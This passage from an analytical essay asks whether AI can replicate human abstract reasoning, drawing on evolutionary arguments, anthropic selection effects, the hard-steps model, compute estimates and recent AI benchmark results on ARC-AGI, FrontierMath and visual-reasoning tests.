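On the logarithmic scale that Arthur also used, these two columns correlate at 0.98, far higher than any reasoning model's text correlates with human response times. They correlate because bigger problems take more work under both methods, even though the methods have almost nothing else in common. Reversing the last problem to 456 × 123 would expose the difference, because the school method would still take 9 steps while the program would drop from 456 additions to 123. Yang and colleagues ran tests of this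 sort inside Llama3-70B, changing one thing that should matter under one account and not under the other. Such tests are much harder to run in a person's prefrontal cortex during reasoning, because surgery or a magnetic pulse can disturb a patch of cortex but cannot swap one concept for another.

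## Whether the evolutionary argument carries over to reasoning

The existence argument does not depend on knowing what the prefrontal cortex computes. It needs only the fact that evolution, which cannot plan, produced people who can reason. In 1976 Moravec compared AI researchers with people who wanted to fly before there were aircraft, and who knew from birds, bats and insects that it could be done. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his conclusion that the evolved examples of intelligence should give engineers "great confidence" of matching them soon. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more formal shape. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons as follows:

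1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something prevents it.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries. Disasters and a decision not to build it are among the things that might prevent it. The argument keeps the same form if "abstract reasoning" replaces "human-level intelligence".

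### Possible is not the same as findable

The evolutionary argument proves that abstract reasoning is physically possible, because one example is enough. But people usually use it to argue that a search of feasible size will find a way to produce reasoning. One example is much weaker evidence for that, just as one person's lottery win is weak evidence that someone else's ticket will win.

Chalmers noted that a critic could say evolution needed an enormous amount of luck to produce intelligence. He suggested adding to the first premise that evolution did so "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who suspects extraordinary luck has to reject that premise instead of the second. This makes the argument tidier, but it adds no evidence that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

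Shulman and Bostrom split the second premise into two claims. One is that if evolution produced intelligence, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution. The other is that if it was not extremely hard for evolution, it will not be extremely hard for engineers. They point out that the claim about engineers needs its own support, and that anyone optimistic enough about engineers can make the case without evolution.

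The evolutionary argument has some support. In the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are fairly easy for an industrial civilisation and hard for evolution. People have theories and can plan several changes at once, while evolution mostly tries small variations on what already exists. How hard something was for evolution is therefore a rough upper limit on how hard it is for us. The claim about evolution itself is weaker.

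### What every observer is bound to find

Shulman and Bostrom ask the reader to imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Intelligent beings on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced intelligence there, just as they would if intelligence evolved easily. Because of this observation selection effect, we may be unable to learn anything about how likely intelligence was to evolve from the fact that it evolved in our ancestors.

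The effect applies only to some abilities. Bats and dolphins navigate by echolocation, and people would exist to study it even if bats had never evolved it. If echolocation were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would not expect to see it. Shulman argues that an engineer can therefore reasonably infer from bats that sonar is not absurdly difficult, but cannot make the same inference about intelligence from people.

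How much the selection effect matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose there are a billion planets with life, and someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. On the "easy" hypothesis, abstract reasoning evolves on half of these planets, and on the "hard" hypothesis it evolves on one in a million.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on each planet | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
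| Planets where reasoning evolves | 500 million | 1,000 |
| Share of reasoning species that find reasoning evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |

Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were randomly selected from all observers who exist. Both hypotheses imply that any such observer will find that reasoning evolved on her planet, so the observation is equally likely under either one and the odds remain even.

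On the self-indication assumption, her existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. If each planet with reasoners has about the same number of them, the easy hypothesis implies 500,000 times as many reasoners, however many planets there are, so the odds become 500,000 to 1 in its favour. She would get the same answer if she ignored the selection effect and treated Earth as a planet picked at random, since 0.5 divided by 0.000001 is 500,000.

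Shulman illustrates the case for self-indication with a radio host who tosses a coin. The host calls one number from the directory if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. The usual objection is that people who don't get a call still exist and can notice that the phone didn't ring, whereas people who are never born don't exist to notice anything.

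The self-indication assumption also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if all the ordinary evidence made the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis a trillion trillion times more likely than the easy one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the easy one is true. If she gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many people like her, she must become certain of it. The assumption also does not favour the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily, because if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and some earlier species might have colonised Earth already.

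Shulman and Bostrom do not choose between the two assumptions. Anyone who prefers self-sampling, or who doesn't want to settle the matter almost without looking at biology, can still use evidence about whether an ability also evolved outside our own ancestry and how long each stage took.

### Eyes outside our own lineage

Vision does well on the first count. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's conclusion that evolving them is "not at all improbable". Biologists call such repetition convergent evolution. Our own eyes may be subject to the selection effect, if only a species with good eyes can produce astronomers, but octopus eyes are not, because human existence did not require octopuses to see.

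Using the numbers from the earlier example, suppose an eye with a lens has an even chance of evolving in another lineage on the easy hypothesis and a one-in-a-million chance on the hard one. If there is only one such lineage to examine, finding the eye there favours "easy" by 500,000 to 1, and the self-sampling assumption now gives that answer too. If there are many, a single find favours "easy" by less, because a rare event has more chances to occur, but 40 finds would more than make up for this.

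Some of the selection effect remains even for eyes. All animal eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and several of the genes that control eye development, including PAX6, were already present in the common ancestor of people, flies and octopuses. If those genes needed extraordinary luck to evolve, every later eye depended on that luck. The same may be true of neurons.

An eye is also only part of vision. The harder problem for engineers was recognising what is in the picture. Other animals can do much of this too. Adrian Dyer and colleagues reported in 2005 that honeybees, which have just under a million neurons, can learn to tell photographs of human faces apart. So animals with brains very unlike ours have developed visual pattern recognition as well as optics.

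### Crows and octopuses

No other living species has anything like the full range of human reasoning, but some have part of it. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools, such as coconut shells that they carry around and hide in. Crows and elephants are also partial cases. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and the line leading to elephants about 100 million years ago.

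Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a New Caledonian crow who bent a straight wire into a hook without being trained to, then used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. The feat is slightly less impressive than it first seemed, since Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend their tools.

Recognising relations is closer to abstract reasoning. Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015 that two hooded crows, after learning to match cards by colour, shape and number, could match pairs of items by relation without further training. When shown a card with two identical shapes, they chose another card with two identical shapes over a card with two different ones, even though the shapes on the chosen card differed from those on the first. A crow might do this by noticing how uniform each card looks, a simpler skill than comparing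 one relation with another.

The best evidence comes from recordings in crows' brains. Birds have no six-layered cortex, but an area towards the back of their forebrain, the nidopallium caudolaterale, seems to do much of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals. It receives information from all the senses and has a rich supply of dopamine. In 2013 Lena Veit and Andreas Nieder recorded from this area while carrion crows did a version of the match and nonmatch task that Wallis, Anderson and Miller gave to monkeys, with cues that the birds saw or heard. The most common kind of activity in the area signalled the rule, regardless of which pictures were shown or whether the cue was seen or heard. The signal was weaker when the birds made mistakes.

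Crows and monkeys both have neurons that signal an abstract rule, although their lineages separated about 300 million years ago and the tissue containing these neurons is laid out very differently. Human existence did not depend on crows having such neurons, so their presence is good evidence, on either assumption about probability, that evolution can get from an early land vertebrate to rule use without extraordinary luck. However, the common ancestor already had a forebrain, basal ganglia and dopamine, so the comparison can't show whether evolving those took luck. The crows, like the monkeys, were also applying rules they had practised for a long time.

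Shulman sees three ways to read such cases. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from a worm-like ancestor, with crows and octopuses part of the way there. There may be a hard step between animals like these and people. Or the ancestor's nervous system may, by luck, have been unusually easy to extend, an advantage all its descendants share. Shulman and Bostrom also worry that octopuses and crows may rely on methods that cannot be scaled up. A chess program, for example, beats every human at chess, but making it larger would not turn it into a general reasoner.

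The absence of a second reasoning species is only weak evidence for the hard step, because the first species to develop technology may prevent any other from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user everywhere. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, with humans "pulling up the ladder" behind them. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Even if they did, Neanderthals shared so much recent ancestry with us that they would hardly count as an independent case.

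### Language as a test case

Language is as rare in evolution as human reasoning. No living species besides humans has a language with a grammar. Researchers dispute its age, but it almost certainly appeared after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Artificial networks became fluent in language less than a decade after they became good at labelling photographs, although anyone who had ranked abilities by how many times they evolved would have expected language to be far harder to build than vision.

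One interpretation is that the number of times an ability evolved is weak evidence of how hard it is to engineer. Another is that engineers never had to solve the problem that evolution did, because people had already written down the answer.

There is a good case for the second interpretation. Evolution had to produce creatures that could develop a language where none existed, and people can still do this. In Nicaragua, deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language with its own grammar, which no teacher had taught them. Networks are less impressive at inventing their own codes. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues had pairs of artificial agents exchange symbols to solve a guessing game. The agents succeeded, but their codes mostly lacked the compositional structure of human language until the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory.

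But exposure to language is not enough without a suitable learner. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace and his colleagues raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people who used sign language with him. Nim learned many signs, but his longer sequences mostly repeated signs or copied what his teachers had just signed. Some evolved difference between the chimpanzee's brain and ours allows a child to learn grammar from the talk around her, and engineers have matched at least that ability with a general-purpose network.

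A language model is trained on far more language than Nim ever saw, though this may matter less for grammar than for knowledge of the world. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, researchers competed to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by her early teens. The best entry did nearly as well as people on a standard test of grammar.

Engineers have therefore replicated the learning of language and, to a much smaller extent, the ability to originate it. If replicating an ability means doing the task about as well as people do, learning is what matters. I think the case of language shows that when people have left plenty of examples of an ability, the fact that it evolved only once and recently is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. The case shows very little about abilities without such examples.

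This makes the selection effect less important. Even if evolution needed a lot of luck to produce people who write, a network can learn from their writing without repeating that luck. The same is true of reasoning, to the extent that people have recorded it in proofs, textbooks, computer programs and arguments. Even the DeepSeek model whose reasoning training included no examples of good reasoning to imitate had first been trained on such text.

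### How the hard-steps model works

Timing is the other kind of evidence that remains useful despite the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the path from simple chemistry to a scientific civilisation includes a few "hard steps", which intelligence requires but which would each usually take longer than the planet can support life. On most planets these steps never all occur, so observers find themselves on the rare planets where they did.

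Carter reasoned from when people appeared. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, so people appeared after roughly four-fifths of the available time had passed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. It would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as the Sun lasts, since the two have little to do with each other. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than the time available, and that Earth was lucky.

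The late arrival of people counts against the idea that the whole process leading to them was very easy, but it does not show which steps were hard. A single hard step at the origin of the first cell could explain the delay, even if brains and reasoning evolved easily by comparison.

The model predicts that hard steps will be about evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare attempts where all five open in time, the two easy locks open quickly, but the three hard ones each take about as long as one another, perhaps a quarter or a third of an hour. A lock that would normally take a million years would also take about that long. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*,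 adds that the time left over at the end should be about as long as the gaps between hard steps.

This happens because a hard step is about equally likely to occur at any moment within a period much shorter than its usual waiting time. On the planets where all *n* steps occur within the available time *T*, their dates are like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The chance that a given gap is shorter than *t* is

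P = 1 − (1 − *t*/*T*)^*n*

which follows from the distribution that Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives for the dates of the steps.

Estimates of *n*, the number of hard steps, vary. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) takes the whole window to be about 5.4 billion years. Treating the 1.1 billion years that remain as an average gap gives about 4 hard steps, while treating the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear as an average gap gives more than 12. Watson's (2008) best guess was 4. Carter favoured 5, or 6 if the first step took place on Mars.

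### The seven million years since the chimpanzee split

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago. With five hard steps in 5.4 billion years, the average gap is 900 million years, and the chance that a given hard step takes less than 7 million is

1 − (1 − 7/5,400)^5 ≈ 0.0065

or about 0.65%. If the difference between an ape's reasoning and a person's were a hard step, it seems to have happened suspiciously fast.

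Moravec's argument is about how much time evolution had to improve reasoning, while the hard-steps calculation is about how much time passed before people could reason at all.

The 0.65% figure is uncertain, because the wait for a step begins when its prerequisites are in place, which may have been long before the split. If human reasoning needed something that only the common ancestor of people and chimpanzees had, the wait was at most 7 million years. But perhaps any early primate, or any animal with a nervous system, could have begun evolving toward it, which would make the wait longer. The table applies the formula to several starting points.

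| When the groundwork was in place | Longest possible wait | Chance that a hard step takes no longer |
|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 7 million years | 0.65% |
| Early primates | 60 million years | 5.4% |
| Common ancestor with crows | 300 million years | 25% |
| Common ancestor with octopuses | 560 million years | 42% |

The calculation is strong evidence against a hard step that depended on some special feature of our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, but hardly any evidence against one that could have happened in many kinds of animal and happened to occur in our lineage. Carter counts the appearance of large-brained humans as the final hard step. The one before it is the origin of large animals about 600 million years ago, and a gap of that length is quite ordinary on his model.

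Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude only that there was probably at most one hard step in the human line since the split. A second would have had to follow the first within 7 million years, and the 0.65% figure does apply to that case. This makes a long series of improbable improvements to the human prefrontal cortex very unlikely, though one is still possible.

Even when the short wait counts against a hard step, it doesn't rule one out. An easy step with a typical wait of 2 million years would have a 97% chance of happening within 7 million, about 150 times the hard step's 0.65%. Someone who initially thought a hard step was ten times as likely as an easy one should end up at odds of about 15 to 1 against it.

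All this rests on some simplifying assumptions:

- **The steps have a fixed order, and each has a constant chance per year** once the previous ones are complete. Delays, such as the time needed for oxygen to build up, shorten the window and change the figures a little.
- **A completed step is permanent.** Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the model to include catastrophes that undo a step.
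- **Evolution can keep trying.** Hanson and colleagues describe "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and allow no recovery. However unlikely such a step is, it adds no waiting time, so the dates cannot reveal it.

The last assumption matters most for reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the first kind of nervous system to evolve takes over every niche, and that only a few kinds can ever support human-level intelligence. Most planets would then have a kind that can't support it. On the rest, intelligence would evolve at an ordinary pace, with no suspicious gap in its history.

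### A reassessment of the hard steps

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. People have proposed the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans as hard steps, mostly because each seems to have happened only once. The team gives two other explanations for an apparently unique event.

Evidence of other origins may have disappeared. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to a bacterium that an ancient cell took in over a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they recognised that the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* had acquired its own photosynthetic bodies from a different bacterium, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years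 ago, nobody today would know about this second origin.

Alternatively, the first lineage to evolve an ability may have prevented others from evolving it. Oxygen-producing bacteria, for example, may have outcompeted every rival before it could perfect the same chemistry. The suggestion that humans kept other species from evolving similar reasoning is an explanation of this kind.

Mills and colleagues also argue that people arrived late because Earth was unsuitable for most of its history. People need an atmosphere with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, so the planet has been fit for long-term human habitation for roughly the last 9% of its history. On this account, each major change occurred reasonably soon after conditions allowed it. The team presents this as a testable alternative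 to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that this leaves the spacing of the major changes unexplained. They are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap is about as long as the time that remains. Without several hard steps, he says, that would be a remarkable coincidence. But the fit is only approximate, since by Mills and colleagues' count the longest gaps are two to three times the shortest. *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy* (2011) reports that a model with seven steps fits poorly, because life began so soon after Earth became habitable.

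The oxygen explanation accounts for the absence of reasoning animals before 400 million years ago, but not for the 400 million years since, when plenty of animals had brains. If the window for reasoning opened then and will close in 1.1 billion years, it lasts 1.5 billion years. A single hard step completed in that window would have a 27% chance of falling in the first 400 million years. So someone could accept the new account of the earlier steps and still think that human reasoning was unlikely. The better reason to doubt that it was unlikely comes from animal studies cited by Mills and colleagues, which find that tool use, problem-solving and the other ingredients of human intelligence all have precursors in other species.

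### How much computation evolution used

If evolution's success was not extraordinary luck, its total effort gives a rough idea of how much searching the problem requires. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost of repeating that effort on a computer. They counted neurons, on the grounds that most of the cost of simulated evolution would come from running each creature's brain to see how well it does:

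1. There are about 10^19 insects alive, with perhaps 100,000 neurons each, which makes 10^24 neurons. They allowed ten times as many to include all other animals.
2. Simulating one neuron takes anything from about one operation per second, for a very abstract model, to 10^10, for a very detailed one.
3. The simulation has to cover a billion years of evolution, and they allowed the computer one year to do it.

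They gave the requirement as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from these inputs, but the lower one should be about 10^34, which is 10^25 neurons multiplied by the billion years of history to be simulated in each year of computing. They judged that even a century of steady improvement in computers would not close the gap.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode worm and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her result:

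10^16 seconds × 10^25 operations per second = 10^41 operations

Shulman and Bostrom give the speed, in operations per second, of a computer that runs for a year, while Cotra gives a total number of operations. Since a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is a total of about 3 × 10^41 operations, which is close to Cotra's figure.

Both estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution by brute force, and they have two weaknesses as upper limits on the difficulty of building intelligence. One, raised by Sempere, is that animals evolved in a world, which a computer would also have to simulate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists estimates for this ranging from 10^45 operations to 10^60, the latter for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. Such detail is probably unnecessary, because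 programs already learn a great deal in very simple artificial worlds.

The selection effect is the other weakness. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, repeating evolution would take about a million simulated planets on average, raising the estimate from 10^41 operations to 10^47. The same review gives that figure as the top of its range for the selection effect. If the chance were one in 10^1000, there would be no useful limit. An estimate of evolution's computation is therefore an upper limit only if we assume that Earth was not exceptionally lucky.

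Engineers should need far less computation than evolution used. Much of evolution's computation went into immune systems, digestion and other things that a computer doesn't need, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, and saw no good way to choose between these. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, Cotra put a weight of only 10% on the possibility that AI would need as much computation as evolution. CeSIA also notes that Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. That is some 10^17 times fewer than the estimate for evolution, and it was enough for PaLM to write fluent prose, though it had human text to learn from.

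We can also learn very little about reasoning in particular from these totals, because almost all of the computation took place in insects, worms and other small animals. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that there were under 10 million people before agriculture, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total. Even if the human line had contained that many neurons for all 7 million years since it split from chimpanzees, it would account for less than one part in a billion of the neural activity in a billion years of evolution. An engineer who started with the equivalent of an ape's brain might have very little of the search left to do, if our ancestors were not unusually lucky in those 7 million years.

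## What the record of AI progress shows

The history of AI since 2012 is more direct evidence than evolution about what engineers find hard. Networks learned to label photographs first, then to write fluently, and only then to solve problems that take many steps. That order suggests reasoning is the hardest of the three, but reasoning scores rose very quickly once they began to improve, and in late 2026 the best models still failed at visual tasks that almost any adult can do.

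### From photographs to research mathematics

Accounts of recent AI progress usually start with the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. A neural network now called AlexNet included the right answer about 85% of the time, compared with about 74% for the next best entry. By 2015 a Microsoft network had reached 96%. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had trained himself on the categories, scored about 95%.

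Fluent writing followed in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. When the company asked people to tell GPT-3's short news articles from articles by human journalists, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But language models were still poor at mathematical reasoning. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested them on problems from school mathematics competitions. The models solved between 3% and 7%, compared with about 40% for a computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics.

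In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of that year's AIME problems on a single attempt. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model that the company had released four months earlier, solved 12%. Harder tests followed, and the best scores on those rose too:

| Test | What it asks for | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | The rule behind a harder set of ARC grid puzzles | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
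| ARC-AGI-3 | Success at unfamiliar games that come without instructions | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answers to research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable because in June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so the correction may explain part of the rise, but it can't explain most of it. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, well above the earlier score of 5%.

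The September scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath both come from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. That November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, mentioned a bigger claim, that Anthropic's Claude had helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not yet examined the proof, and it is not evidence until mathematicians confirm it.

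### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of turn-based games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by exploring. No textbook explains how to win, so high scores can't easily be explained by recall of published instructions. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, and made up a shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. Marcus had argued that AI would need explicit symbols like these, and Astra produced them without anyone building a symbol system into the network.

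The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second harness also cost less to run, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

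OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the two settings on. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, and the standard harness remains the fairer way to compare companies. But the result suggests that some of the very low early scores came from models losing track of their earlier thinking, which would also hurt the performance of a person left with only written notes after each move.

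Outside researchers raised the score another way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July 2026 entry by Jens Lehmann and two colleagues that scored 100% on the public demonstration games for $2,986. Their system can have a program written to simulate the game, and it tests that program before planning with it. The public games are a weaker test than the hidden ones because developers can examine them while building their systems.

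ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a group can solve every puzzle even if no member comes close to doing so alone. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and that the designers kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. If ten people try each puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed on 99.8% of the puzzles, although the average person scores only 60%. On the first ARC set, two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, while a much larger group averaged 64% on a public set.

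### What models still get wrong in pictures

In November 2026, models still could not reliably answer some visual questions that people find easy, even though networks had supposedly mastered vision a decade earlier. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a test made of such questions. One shows three egg trays and asks how many eggs they can hold. Others ask the model to follow a line through a tangle or read a label. The researchers kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly and nobody could answer it from the text alone. They then removed the questions that models already answered reliably, which left 2,876.

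GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models, with 65.6% overall. It scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart but only 27.5% on counting, which was still the highest counting score of any model.

Even these figures are generous, because a model got credit if any of its three attempts at a question was right. Astra's accuracy on a single attempt was somewhere between about 30% and its score of 65.6%. It would be about 30% if Astra had the same chance *p* of answering every question correctly on each attempt, since 1 − (1 − *p*)³ would then equal 65.6%. It would be 65.6% if Astra always gave the same answer to the same question.

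These failures have been seen before. Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *The Percept-V Challenge*, tested models' basic perception with deliberately simple images that required hardly any knowledge or reasoning. People did very well, but the models did poorly, even though the researchers had expected them to find the images very easy. The models' scores fell quickly as the number of objects in the images increased.

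*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examines why models fail on questions that require some reasoning about a scene. It assigns a main cause to each of 8,573 failures by 24 models, and attributes 66% of the failures on still images to perception. Models misread which way something was facing, misidentified objects, misjudged whether one thing would fit another, or took two things that overlapped in the picture to be lined up in space. A lamp-post far behind a man, for example, can look as though it grows out of his head. When the researchers let four of the models work as agents over several steps, nearly every kind of error became at least 19% less common. Overlap errors only fell from 102 to 101, which suggests that more thinking does little good when a model has misread the scene.

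A score on a test built from questions that AI finds hard mostly shows how far models have come since the test was designed. Su and colleagues chose questions for HumanSightBench that models got wrong, and the designers of the ARC tests also look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Astra's scores of 27.5% on counting and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't show that counting eggs is the harder problem. HumanSightBench was brand new, and its best overall score at release was far above the 0.50% that the best model scored when ARC-AGI-3 came out.

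Perception is also improving. On the counting questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a few months later, scored 27.5%. Su and colleagues did not test the models that came out around the time of their paper, such as those OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A production line is much more predictable than a home or a street, so the robots' success there is only modest evidence about the kind of perception Moravec had in mind.

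### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

Comparing a model's results on different tests can't show whether it fails at seeing or at reasoning, because the tests differ in too many ways. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute avoided this problem by presenting the same puzzles in two forms. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles that are simpler than the originals and are each built around one concept, such as inside and outside, or same and different.

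*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the version of GPT-4 that could see images did substantially worse on these puzzles than the text-only version. The same group repeated the comparison with three reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). These models saw each grid either as a table of digits that stood for colours or as a picture, which is how people saw it.

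| | Text | Picture | Picture, with the option of running Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

Each puzzle had the same rule in both forms, so if the models had failed only at reasoning, their scores would have been similar on both. The models often got the size of the grid wrong when it was given as a picture. Code helped o3 because it let the model read the grid with image-processing software.

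A correct grid does not prove that the model found the right rule, so Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words and checked it by hand. One puzzle showed a row of coloured cells, and the answer was the colour in the middle. A person gave almost exactly that rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This fits the examples and gives the right answer, but it depends on the numerical order of digits that were only meant to label colours.

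About 27% of o3's correct answers to the text version came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. When o3 worked from pictures using code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The gap was wider for Gemini, at 23.5% and 5.8%. So accuracy overstated how well the models grasped the concepts in the text version and understated it in the picture version.

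This is the best available evidence on which ability fails, and it mostly suggests that vision does. It doesn't rule out a failure of reasoning, because the models relied on less abstract rules than people did even when they could read the grid perfectly. But nobody has tested people on the digit version, and they might take the same shortcuts. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct answers, and all three models date from 2025.

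Beger and colleagues ran a smaller test on a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@". Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on the first ARC set and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had become too used to the digits from training on ARC puzzles. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, because it processes text in chunks that might not line up with the puzzle's cells.

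Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, dealt with the familiarity problem by generating 1,600 new puzzles. They tested only models that anyone can download, and gave them the puzzles as text. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the answers right. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of something, 40% on puzzles about order and 33% on puzzles about counting. Because the puzzles contained no pictures, poor vision alone can't explain the trouble with counting, although picking out shapes from a table of digits is a little like seeing.

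Each rule came with ten grids to complete, and no model got all ten right for as many as 24% of the rules. The researchers take this as a sign of inconsistency, but it also shows some grasp of the rules. If the best model had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would have completed all ten only about 1% of the time.

### Data and computation

The order in which AI abilities arrived does not show how much computation each one required. The table gives rough figures for three landmark systems, where computation means the total number of operations in training.

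| System | Training data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1.2 million labelled photographs | About 5 × 10^17 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words | About 3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), base model | 14.8 trillion tokens | About 3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoning training | Problems with answers a program can check | About 4% of the base model's processor time |

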